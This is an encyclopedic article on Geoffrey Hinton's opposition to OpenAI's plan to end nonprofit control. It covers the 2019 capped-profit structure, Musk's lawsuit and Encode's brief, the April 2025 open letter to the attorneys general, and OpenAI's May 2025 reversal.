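# Geoffrey Hinton's opposition to OpenAI's for-profit restructuring

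## How OpenAI was governed and the change Hinton opposed

Geoffrey Hinton, a professor emeritus of computer science at the University of Toronto, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for helping to develop neural networks, the technology behind current AI systems. From December 2024, he opposed a plan by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to move control of its business from a nonprofit to a for-profit company. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and in October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed a revised restructuring to go ahead. Under the final terms, summarized in OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, and investors hold ordinary stock instead of stakes with capped returns.

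### The 2015 nonprofit and its Charter

Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. They did not want Google, which owned DeepMind, the leading AI laboratory at the time, to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Not for Private Gain (2025), the open letter that Hinton later signed, reproduces a May 2015 email in which Altman suggested that the technology could belong to the world "via some sort of nonprofit" while the people building it received startup-like pay.

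A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. Its directors have a fiduciary duty to the charitable purpose in its founding documents, which means they are legally required to put that purpose ahead of their own interests. OpenAI's purpose has had more than one wording. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, quotes a certificate of incorporation under which the corporation would fund AI research and share the results openly "when applicable". The articles as amended in April 2020, on which the open letter relies, say the purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not "the private gain of any person". That wording does not require OpenAI to build AGI itself. Brockman made the same point in a 2019 interview, saying "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it".

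OpenAI also published a Charter, a short list of principles for pursuing its mission. It says "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and promises to minimize conflicts of interest among staff and stakeholders. Its most unusual commitment is that if another project that shares OpenAI's values and takes safety seriously comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The Charter also contains the main argument for growth, which is that OpenAI cannot influence how AGI affects society unless it works at the cutting edge.

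Donations funded OpenAI's early years. *Why OpenAI's structure must evolve to advance our mission* (OpenAI, 2024) reports $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, plus computing credits from Amazon, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud.

### The capped-profit company of 2019

That money soon looked small, because OpenAI's researchers had found that progress depended heavily on computing power. By 2019 the organization estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build AGI. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter from its lawyers to California's attorney general.

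OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP, later a limited liability company, which could sell stakes to investors and grant them to employees. OpenAI (2019) called it a "capped-profit" company. Each investor negotiated a cap on returns, and anything above it belonged to the nonprofit. For the first round, the cap was 100 times the investment, so someone who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI expected lower multiples in later rounds. A cap that high would limit returns only if the company became enormously valuable, but OpenAI expected that if it succeeded, it would generate "orders of magnitude" more value than it would owe to investors and staff.

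Investors put in just over $100 million in the first round, and Microsoft then invested $1 billion. This money paid for computing and salaries, and the investors, including Microsoft, would receive returns up to their caps. The nonprofit had two claims on the profits. It received its own capped stake, based on an independent valuation, in exchange for the assets it transferred to the subsidiary in 2019, and it had the right to whatever remained after everyone had reached their caps.

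The nonprofit's board had authority over the whole structure. The nonprofit wholly owned a manager company, OpenAI GP LLC, which had the power to run the for-profit. According to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI's Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*, as of September 2025 a holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors and owned most of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit business, in which Microsoft had a minority economic interest. Microsoft had invested billions for a share of the profits but did not get a seat on the nonprofit's board.

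The operating agreement, the contract that governs a limited liability company, also set out what the business was for. Under it, the company's duty to the mission and the Charter would "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". Investors saw this before they paid. The agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), an investment entity tied to OpenAI, opens with the same notice and adds that the company might never make a profit and could put all its cash back into research. Investors also read that they should regard their money "in the spirit of a donation".

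Only a minority of OpenAI's directors could hold financial stakes in the for-profit at any one time, and only directors without stakes could vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict, including on payouts. OpenAI later described its board as majority independent, but as ProMarket points out, "independent" meant only that a director held no equity in the for-profit, so a director with other business ties to the company could still count. OpenAI also excluded AGI from its commercial licenses. Microsoft had rights only to pre-AGI technology, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

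### Altman's firing and Hinton's remarks

In November 2023 the board fired Altman as chief executive. Employees threatened to leave together for Microsoft, Altman returned within days, and most of the directors behind the firing lost their seats. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats the episode as evidence that OpenAI's structure held off shareholders but still let employees and a supplier with large stakes in future profits push the organization toward profit. OpenAI's lawyers, however, say the nonprofit came out stronger, with five new independent directors, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. Those changes do not really answer the objection, because a board whose decisions staff can overturn by threatening to resign has less power than its legal documents give it.

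One of the directors who had fired Altman was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a former student of Hinton's. Sutskever quickly regretted the firing, but on 8 October 2024, at a virtual press conference the University of Toronto held to mark the Nobel Prize, Hinton said he was "particularly proud of the fact that one of my students fired Sam Altman". Asked why, he replied that OpenAI had set out to develop AGI and ensure that it was safe, but that over time "Sam Altman was much less concerned with safety than with profits", which he called unfortunate. ABC News' *AI is having its Nobel moment* and Hetzner's (2024) *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he's proud* both reported these remarks. OpenAI responded that it was proud of delivering "the most capable and safest AI systems".

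Hinton had left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers of AI, particularly the loss of human control over machines smarter than people. His October remarks fit that concern, but they were about Altman's priorities, not OpenAI's legal form. Hetzner, the reporter, connected them to the company's structure by mentioning in the same article that Altman was trying to shed its nonprofit status. Hinton made that connection himself only after OpenAI had published a plan.

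### The plan of 27 December 2024

In the December 2024 post, OpenAI proposed turning its existing for-profit into a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares. The PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would exchange its interest in the old company for shares in the new one, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would then hire its own leadership and staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI predicted that the nonprofit would be one of the best-resourced in history.

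The post presents this as giving each half of the organization a proper role. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) is clearer about the effect on control, describing the original proposal as one that would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit's activities. The nonprofit would have become a wealthy shareholder with a grant-making program.

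A PBC is a for-profit company whose directors must, under Delaware law, balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI proposed its existing mission as that benefit. Anthropic, a rival AI company, uses the same legal form. Under the 2019 operating agreement the mission outranked profit, whereas a PBC's directors may weigh one against the other, and courts defer heavily to their decisions if they act with care and without conflicts of interest. Only shareholders, not members of the public, can sue over how directors do this balancing. A May 2025 follow-up letter from Not for Private Gain (2025), which Hinton did not sign, says there is no reported case of shareholders enforcing a PBC's public benefit in the decade or so since Delaware created the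 form.

OpenAI gave several reasons for the change, most of them about money. It said that large companies were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI and that it once again needed more capital than it had imagined. Its lawyers later said that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion in 2025 and Google $75 billion, and that Musk's company xAI had already raised more than $12 billion. OpenAI argued that investors at that scale wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". Many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because the company could not offer them ordinary, easily understood shares.

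In a court filing quoted in the open letter, OpenAI also argued that every significant competitor could offer conventional equity to the engineers OpenAI was trying to hire and keep. Investors had insisted on terms that let them drop certain funding commitments or take their money back with interest if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure by a deadline. According to the Fletcher School, a $6.6 billion round would have turned into debt without a conversion.

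OpenAI's remaining reason was about governance. It wrote that under the existing structure, the board could not "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission", and the nonprofit could not easily do anything beyond controlling the for-profit. OpenAI could also point out that when it announced the 2019 design, it had warned that it might update the arrangements as the world changed, while remaining committed to the mission.

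The financial case was serious, since a laboratory that cannot buy computing or keep its researchers will not have much influence over AGI. But it mainly supports replacing profit caps with ordinary shares, and it does not show that the nonprofit had to give up control. OpenAI adopted ordinary shares in October 2025 with the nonprofit still in control, and two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment. The governance reason bears more directly on control, and it comes close to restating the purpose of the 2019 structure, which was to stop the board from putting investors ahead of the mission.

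### Why two attorneys general had a say

An ordinary company could have made this change with the consent of its directors and investors, but a charity's beneficiary is the public, which cannot easily sue. Typically, only the directors and the state's chief legal officer, the attorney general, can sue to enforce the duties of a charity's board. OpenAI answered to two attorneys general: Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and Rob Bonta of California, where it holds its charitable assets. Each could examine whether the plan served the nonprofit's charitable purpose and go to court to protect that purpose. A fair price for the nonprofit's stake would not necessarily settle the matter, because the law requires a charity to use its assets for the purpose for which it received them.

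Both offices had begun their inquiries before OpenAI published its plan. Jennings's review lasted more than a year and ended in October 2025, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) describes an investigation lasting a year and a half. OpenAI cooperated with both offices, although its lawyers left open how far California's authority reached and which state's law applied.

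The attorneys general had power over the business only through the nonprofit, because they could hold the nonprofit's board to its charitable purpose and that board ran the company that built the AI. If the PBC had taken over, they would still have supervised the nonprofit and its shares, but would have had no direct authority over a PBC board that chose profit over its stated benefit, unless it committed a crime.

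Private citizens had few ways around this. In California a person can apply for relator status, which is permission to sue in the state's name, but Bonta's office refused Musk's application in April 2025. Musk was already suing OpenAI on his own behalf. That case ended in May 2026, when a jury rejected his claims (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

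## Hinton's support for Musk's request to block the change, December 2024

Hinton's first public objection to OpenAI's plan was a three-sentence statement. Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy, published it in a press release at the end of December 2024, after filing a brief in support of part of Musk's lawsuit. Hinton had not joined the lawsuit or signed the brief, and the statement did not mention Musk.

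### Musk's request and Encode's brief

On 29 November 2024, four weeks before OpenAI published its plan, Musk, xAI and Shivon Zilis, a director of Musk's company Neuralink, asked a federal court in Oakland, California, to restrain OpenAI, Microsoft and others until it had decided the case (*Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2024). They asked the court to bar agreements under which OpenAI's investors promised not to fund competitors such as xAI, and to bar overlaps between the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft. They also asked it to block any step toward converting the nonprofit into a for-profit enterprise, along with any transfer of its important assets, and to keep the nonprofit from doing business with companies in which a defendant had a material financial interest.

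Encode filed an amicus brief, a submission by someone who is not a party to the case, supporting only the order against the conversion. According to Encode's *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024), Musk's side consented to the filing, while OpenAI and Microsoft did not. Microsoft also filed a separate opposition, which Law360 lists among the case documents. Encode told the court that no party's lawyers had written any of the brief and that only Encode and its own lawyers had paid for it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the brief. She later rejected one from former OpenAI employees because it made factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues.

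A plaintiff seeking a preliminary injunction must normally show a likely win at trial, irreparable harm without the order, a balance of hardships in the plaintiff's favor and a benefit to the public. Encode addressed only the public benefit. It argued that people have an interest in safe AI whether or not they believe AI could cause human extinction, and that OpenAI's duties as a charity protected that interest. Delaware courts have held that those who run a charitable corporation have "a special duty to advance its charitable goals", but under the state's public benefit corporation (PBC) statute, directors owe no such duty to the people the company is meant to benefit.

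Encode named two safeguards that the restructuring would remove, one of which was the stop-and-assist commitment. It asked how a company that had to seek returns for investors could legally stop competing with a rival and start helping it. This overstates the obstacle, since a PBC's directors would have been free to keep the commitment. But an attorney general could no longer have argued that ignoring it violated the charitable purpose.

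The other safeguard was an emergency power that Altman described in an October 2022 text message, which OpenAI published in December 2024. He wrote that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety". A board with that power could wipe out investors' stakes if their claims conflicted with a safe decision. Encode argued that this would be impossible after the restructuring. But its evidence for the power was the text message, and it cited no clause of the operating agreement showing how a cancellation would work.

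Encode's last argument was that control over the development of AGI is a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price. Encode relied on OpenAI's warning to investors that it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI, and on Altman's statement that AGI would "get built exactly once". If both are right, no payment could compensate the nonprofit for losing control of that event. Someone who expects AGI to arrive gradually, from several companies, might put a price on control. Even so, the argument exposed a gap in OpenAI's plan. The company offered the nonprofit fair value for its financial stake but said much less about the value of control.

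### What Hinton said

In the press release, Encode (2024) quoted Hinton as saying that OpenAI "was founded as an explicitly safety-focused non-profit" and made safety promises in its Charter. He added that OpenAI had received "numerous tax and other benefits" from its non-profit status. Letting it "tear all of that up when it becomes inconvenient", he said, would send "a very bad message to other actors in the ecosystem".

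That statement was Hinton's only show of support. Four lawyers from the firm Raines Feldman Littrell submitted the brief on behalf of Encode alone, and it does not name Hinton. Its closest reference to him is a mention of "recent winners of Nobel Prizes" among those who, like Altman, had signed a 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Hemmadi (2025), in *Hinton blasts OpenAI's bid to become for-profit firm*, accurately reported that Hinton had backed Encode, which had backed Musk's case. At most, Hinton supported one of the four orders Musk wanted.

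In its release dated 29 December, Encode said it had filed the brief "today", but the court's stamp and the lawyers' signature on the brief are both dated 27 December. Encode therefore filed it on the day OpenAI published its plan, two days before the release.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also gave Encode a statement, arguing that the nonprofit would be giving up its ability to stop OpenAI from exposing humanity to existential risk. Hinton's statement was about whether an organization that had made promises, and benefited from them, should be free to drop them. He did not mention existential risk, though he has often warned of it.

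Hinton's claim about OpenAI's promises is largely correct, but he overstated the emphasis on safety at its founding. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) reproduces the purpose clause from OpenAI's original certificate, which says that the technology will benefit the public and does not mention safety. By August 2017, though, OpenAI was telling California's charity registry that it wanted to "help the world build safe AI technology", and its Charter makes clear commitments to safety.

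It is less clear that the plan would have broken these promises. OpenAI meant to keep its mission as the PBC's stated benefit, and the Charter does not promise that OpenAI will always be a nonprofit. In its May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI said it "is and will remain fully compliant with its legal obligations". Hinton's phrase about tearing everything up is too strong if it refers to the wording of the promises, but fairer if it refers to their legal force, because the plan would have taken control away from the nonprofit's directors.

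OpenAI received tax benefits, but Hinton gave no figure and did not say what the other benefits were. Donors to a charity can usually deduct their gifts from their taxable income, and Musk alone gave more than $44 million. These sums are small next to the billions Microsoft later invested in the for-profit subsidiary. OpenAI could also reply that a charity may exchange an asset for its full value, because the charity then keeps the wealth that taxpayers helped to build. The tax benefits justify public scrutiny of the deal, but they do not show that every version of it would have been wrong.

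Hinton offered no evidence in the statement for his prediction about other actors. His reasoning is plausible, because if one laboratory can abandon a commitment when competition makes it inconvenient, others have less reason to keep theirs. But if a court held OpenAI to its charitable form, founders might also decide not to start charities at all. OpenAI dropped its plan to end nonprofit control, so it is unknown which effect would have been stronger.

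### OpenAI's accusations against Musk

In its opposition to Musk's motion, OpenAI called the request "just another evidence-free effort to harass a competitor", as quoted in Law360's *Feds Back Musk's Microsoft-OpenAI Board Overlap Concerns*. OpenAI also pointed out that Musk had not named any investor who had refused to fund xAI because of a boycott.

On 10 February 2025, while the judge was still considering Musk's motion for an injunction, a consortium led by Musk offered $97.375 billion for all of OpenAI's assets. OpenAI told the court that Musk was trying to buy the same assets he had said must not be transferred. Musk's lawyers called the offer "entirely irrelevant" to the injunction, and OpenAI's board rejected the offer. In counterclaims filed on 9 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) described it as a "sham bid" and part of a campaign that also included press attacks, harassing legal claims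 and hostile posts to Musk's more than 200 million followers on X.

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reported that he asked them to look into "improper and anti-competitive behavior" by Musk, who he said had repeatedly tried to take control of the nonprofit for personal gain. Varghese reported for Reuters that Kwon also said Musk's claim for more than $100 billion would cripple OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, and that Musk's court filings implied the attorneys general had not investigated the restructuring thoroughly. According to ArcaMax, Kwon cited a *New Yorker* article that said Musk had hired investigators to compile damaging research on Altman. California's office said only that it was reviewing the letter. OpenAI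 sent the letter three weeks before the trial, when it had an obvious interest in discrediting Musk.

California's attorney general shared OpenAI's doubt that Musk spoke for the public. When he declined to join the lawsuit in April 2025, his office said it did not see how Musk's action served the state's public interest, as Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

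Musk's interests do not rebut Hinton's argument, because whether OpenAI made safety promises and should have to keep them does not depend on who is suing. His interests matter more to the choice of who should enforce those promises. xAI stood to gain from any delay at OpenAI, and a private plaintiff can settle or change his demands whenever it suits him. Musk's $97 billion takeover bid also conflicts with the argument Hinton had endorsed through Encode, that the nonprofit should not give up control at any price. An attorney general better represents the public, and in April 2025 Hinton welcomed an effort directed at the attorneys general that did not involve Musk.

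Hinton has since made clear that he distrusts both Altman and Musk. In *AI 'godfather' takes aim at Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg*, Koopman (2026) interviewed him for the London newspaper City AM about Britain's dependence on American technology companies. Hinton called the situation particularly dangerous because of the character of some of the people involved. He named Altman, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and said "I wouldn't buy a used car from any of them". He said that he too would have fired Altman in 2023, but joked that he would have waited until after a funding round. He credited Sutskever with "a strong moral compass" and little talent for political manipulation, and called Altman "the exact opposite". The interview appeared on 5 November 2026, almost two years after the Encode statement, so it doesn't prove what Hinton thought of Musk in 2024, but it makes loyalty to Musk an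 unlikely explanation for his position.

### The injunction ruling of March 2025

At a hearing on 4 February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers criticized Musk's filings as vague and overbroad but added that "something is going to trial in this case", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025). On 4 March she denied all four requests. The evidence for an investor boycott consisted mostly of newspaper articles, and xAI had raised over $11 billion anyway. The two people Musk accused of linking the boards of OpenAI and Microsoft had left their positions at OpenAI before he raised the claim. Neither Musk nor Zilis belonged to any of the groups that California law allows to sue over self-dealing.

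The request to stop the conversion came closer to succeeding. It depended on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, meaning that he gave the money for a stated charitable purpose and OpenAI was legally bound to use it that way. Fortune (2025) said the entire case would depend on this question. There was no contract or gift agreement, only emails. In 2015 Altman told Musk that OpenAI would be a nonprofit "for the good of the world", and Musk agreed. In September 2017 Musk threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it committed to staying a nonprofit, and Altman answered, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found the emails "highly suggestive" but called Musk's chance of winning "a toss-up", which was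 not enough for an injunction.

Gonzalez Rogers was more sympathetic on the other parts of the test. She wrote that if a trust existed, preventing a breach would be in the public interest, and she saw no unfairness in keeping OpenAI's structure as it was until a quick trial. She also agreed that there is "significant and irreparable harm" when the public's money funds a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit, which is similar to Hinton's point about tax benefits. However, she thought Musk's own bid for OpenAI's assets undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

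NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025) reported that Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor, took the ruling to mean that there might well be a trust and "a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan", but that the judge needed more evidence. That is a reasonable reading, but her views on the public interest and the balance of hardships depended on a trust she had not yet found to exist. Her discussion of the public interest relied on OpenAI's founding documents. She did not adopt Encode's reasoning about AI safety or cite its brief.

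The toss-up was whether Musk could show that OpenAI had bound itself to him as a donor, a narrower matter than the promises to the public that Hinton was talking about. An attorney general would not have had to prove a bargain with Musk. Delaware's attorney general had filed her own brief telling the court that she was already reviewing the plan and would seek an injunction if necessary. She took no position on Musk's request.

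Gonzalez Rogers offered to hold an early trial on the conversion in the fall of 2025 because of "the public interest at stake", and to put the remaining claims on hold. Courthouse News' *No injunction for Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* (2025) noted that the full case would otherwise probably not be ready until 2027 or 2028.

### The trial and verdict of 2026

The trial began on 27 April 2026. By then the restructuring was complete, with the nonprofit still in control, and Musk wanted the court to undo it. He also sought $150 billion in damages, to be paid to charity, and Altman's removal from the board. Over three weeks the jury heard from Musk, Altman, Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive and two of the directors who had fired Altman. Musk told jurors the case was simple because "it's not OK to steal a charity". According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle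 with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. It also argued that Musk knew this and sued because he could not have sole control. Brockman disclosed that his stake was worth about $30 billion.

On 18 May, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. He had filed his federal complaint in August 2024, more than five years after OpenAI created its capped-profit subsidiary. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The claim that Microsoft had helped OpenAI commit the breach also failed.

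Goldman (2026) explained in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that the jury did not rule on the merits. A time limit ends a claim whether or not the defendant did anything wrong, so the court never decided whether a charitable trust existed or whether OpenAI had breached one. OpenAI won the case without the court approving its treatment of its founding promises, and Hinton's argument gained no legal support either.

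Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the date the time limit ran out was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's answer.

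## The April 2025 letter to the attorneys general and OpenAI's answer

On 17 April 2025, six weeks after Musk failed to get his injunction, Hinton and more than 30 others wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, asking them to stop OpenAI's restructuring. They published the letter on 23 April under the title *Not for Private Gain*.

### Hinton and the other signatories

Three people wrote most of the letter, according to *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*, an article in Obsolete, a newsletter about AI and capitalism. They were Page Hedley, a lawyer who had advised OpenAI on policy and ethics in 2017 and 2018; Sunny Gandhi, political director of Encode, which had published Hinton's December statement; and Tyler Whitmer, founder of the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. Hinton signed the letter, as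 did his fellow Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, both economists, the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, Stuart Russell, and ten former OpenAI employees, including Hedley.

Hinton also released his own short statement, quoted in AP News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* (2025). He said he liked OpenAI's mission and added, "I would like them to execute that mission instead of enriching their investors". He said he was happy to see "an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission that does not involve Elon Musk". Hedley told AP that some signatories supported Musk's lawsuit, while others were "understandably cynical" about it because Musk ran a rival company. On 28 April Hinton posted on X that he had joined the letter urging a halt to the restructuring. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Restructuring Faces Legal Challenge* (2025) reported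 the post but named the US Department of Justice as a recipient, when the letter had gone to Delaware's attorney general.

In December, Hinton had talked about broken promises and tax benefits. In April he contrasted the mission with investors' profits, and his "instead of" overstated the choice. OpenAI had been offering investors a return since 2019, and the dispute was over whether the mission or profit should come first when they conflicted. The letter's signatories were more careful, accepting in a footnote that a commercial company could in principle build AGI responsibly. But they said OpenAI had committed itself "to a higher standard" and had repeatedly benefited from being a charity.

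### Six safeguards and the charitable purpose

The signatories argued that building AGI was only one way for OpenAI to serve its charitable purpose. They quoted the Charter, under which OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". On this reading, building AGI first has no value in itself to the charity, and a change that helped OpenAI do so but weakened its duty to the public could work against its purpose.

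The signatories relied on *Oberly v. Kirby*, a 1991 Delaware case. Under that ruling, an action that poses "a palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's goals is beyond the corporation's powers, and approval by directors with no personal stake does not make it binding. The signatories said that giving up control of OpenAI met this test. OpenAI's lawyers instead saw the threat in OpenAI being overtaken by better-funded companies with no charitable mission. OpenAI withdrew the plan before any court could rule on the dispute.

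The signatories used Altman's May 2023 testimony to Congress to show what nonprofit control protected. He had said OpenAI's unusual structure "ensures it remains focused on" its long-term mission, and had listed the features that did so. The signatories compared these features and the Charter's stop-and-assist commitment with the December 2024 plan. All six safeguards in their table existed under the 2019 structure. The last column below comes from a follow-up letter about OpenAI's May 2025 revision of the plan.

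| Safeguard | Kept under the December 2024 plan? | Kept under the May 2025 plan? |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | No | No by default |
| Leaders have a fiduciary duty to the charitable purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce | No | No by default |
| Profit caps, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Rumored no | No |
| A commitment to a majority-independent board | Unknown | Unknown |
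| AGI belongs to the nonprofit, for humanity's benefit | No by default | No by default |
| The stop-and-assist commitment | Unknown | Unknown |

Only the first two losses were certain in April, because they followed from the law on public benefit corporations (PBCs). The entry on profit caps relied on press reports, and two others recorded only that OpenAI had not said what it would do. *Not for Private Gain* pointed out that even if the PBC adopted the Charter, it could later abandon those commitments without a mission-related reason.

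Ownership of AGI could matter more than any of the financial terms. Under the 2019 structure, the nonprofit could have offered AGI at a subsidized price or handed it to a government body. The signatories assumed that under the new plan AGI would belong to the PBC and its investors, since OpenAI had not said otherwise.

### Price and competition

Encode had already argued in December that no payment could make up for the loss of control. The April signatories compared the restructuring to a nonprofit dedicated to the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project to a company in 1943 so that it could pursue other charitable work. They also cited a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop the Hershey charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in Hershey Foods. By their account, the court found that even a premium for control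 would have been inadequate.

The analogy works well against OpenAI's actual proposal to spend the nonprofit's wealth on fields such as health care and education, but less well as proof that no sale could ever be right. OpenAI was one of several companies that might build AGI, as the signatories acknowledged when discussing competition with China. Obsolete suggested an exception to their rule, in which a fully independent nonprofit with $150 billion lobbied for binding safeguards on advanced AI. Such a nonprofit might do more for the mission than one controlling a single laboratory that others could overtake, but OpenAI had not proposed anything like it.

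OpenAI's main reason for the change was that it needed ordinary shares to compete for money and staff. The signatories replied that the 2019 structure was supposed to put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. They argued that a competitive advantage would serve the mission only if humanity would be better off with OpenAI building AGI before its rivals. They doubted this, citing press reports that OpenAI had rushed safety tests to meet a release date and had never given its safety team the 20% of computing power it had promised. If the aim was for an American company to build AGI before a Chinese one, they said, OpenAI could offer its computing power and staff to another American company or to the government.

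Those safety failures all happened while the nonprofit was in control, so they could equally suggest that its control was not worth much. The signatories anticipated this objection and answered that an enforceable commitment should be enforced, not removed. Such a commitment only helps if someone is willing to enforce it, so they asked the attorneys general to do much more than block the plan.

The signatories gave the attorneys general 13 questions to put to OpenAI, including what alternatives its board had considered, whether any directors stood to receive equity, and what had changed since Altman's testimony. They asked the attorneys general to halt the restructuring and preserve the safeguards, including the profit caps. They also wanted the board to have its own staff and budget, and a majority of members with no financial interest in the business. They said that any director who had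 undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring should be removed, and that an independent body might be needed to oversee the reforms.

### OpenAI's reply and its reversal on 5 May

OpenAI first answered in a statement to the press, saying that "our nonprofit will be strengthened" and that any changes would help the broader public benefit from AI. It compared the planned PBC to Anthropic, "where some of these former employees now work", and to xAI, adding that those companies did not support a nonprofit. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, printed the statement and a correction from the letter's organizers, who said that none of the former OpenAI employees who signed worked at Anthropic. OpenAI's statement did not address the letter's main objection, which was to the loss of nonprofit control.

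On 5 May, 12 days after the letter became public, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The for-profit would still become a PBC with the same mission, and the nonprofit would be a large shareholder in it. OpenAI would remove the profit caps. Altman wrote that they had "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort" but did not in a world with many AGI companies. But if competition makes enormous returns unlikely, the caps would rarely have taken effect, and investors would have had little reason to object to them except that they were unfamiliar.

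Altman told reporters that raising money would "maybe be easier" for a "fully normal company", but that the revised structure was "well over the bar of what we need to be able to fundraise" (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). This supports one of the letter's central points. The signatories had said that OpenAI never explained why simplifying its capital structure required an end to nonprofit control, and Altman was now saying that it did not. SoftBank's finance chief said that from the company's perspective "nothing has really changed", according to Obsolete's *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*. That could mean investors had never needed the nonprofit to give up control, or that they did not expect its control to have much effect.

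OpenAI said it had decided "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking with the offices of both attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice gave the officials more of the credit, saying the change came "after engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Jennings had opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before Hinton signed the letter, and her office said that keeping the nonprofit in control had been one of her priorities from the start. The officials also had leverage because OpenAI needed both of them to accept the terms of its restructuring. Goldman reported that OpenAI had to complete a restructuring by the end of 2025 to secure all of a $40 billion funding round.

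"Civic leaders" may not have included Hinton and the other signatories. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers used the phrase for a different group, the California nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations that had petitioned Bonta on 9 April. OpenAI also faced pressure from Musk's case, which was heading for trial. The letter may have given the attorneys general useful legal arguments or strengthened their position in the talks, but the public record does not show how much effect it had apart from the other pressures on OpenAI that spring.

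### Who appoints the directors and what the directors owe

The announcement did not define "control". OpenAI's lawyers gave details on 15 May in a letter to Bonta. They were answering the 9 April petition, not Hinton. That petition came from a separate coalition largely concerned with whether the nonprofit would get a fair price. The lawyers promised that the nonprofit would have "sole power to appoint PBC directors" and could remove them "at any time, for any reason". The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent for significant decisions, including a sale of the company or a change to its mission.

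The lawyers complained that the petitioners had wrongly accused OpenAI of planning to end the nonprofit's control over its core work. Obsolete noted that this was publicly understood to be OpenAI's plan when the petitioners wrote their letter. The lawyers also said that powerful detractors, including Musk, had "sponsored a false narrative" for commercial reasons. Not for Private Gain told Obsolete that it had received no money from Musk or any other OpenAI competitor.

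The two sides had a more substantial disagreement over what the charity owned. The lawyers said its assets were "principally" its financial stakes in the for-profit, and that it had lost nothing because nobody had diverted those stakes. The April signatories thought its most important asset was the power to decide how OpenAI developed and used AGI, so the exact powers of the nonprofit's board became the main issue.

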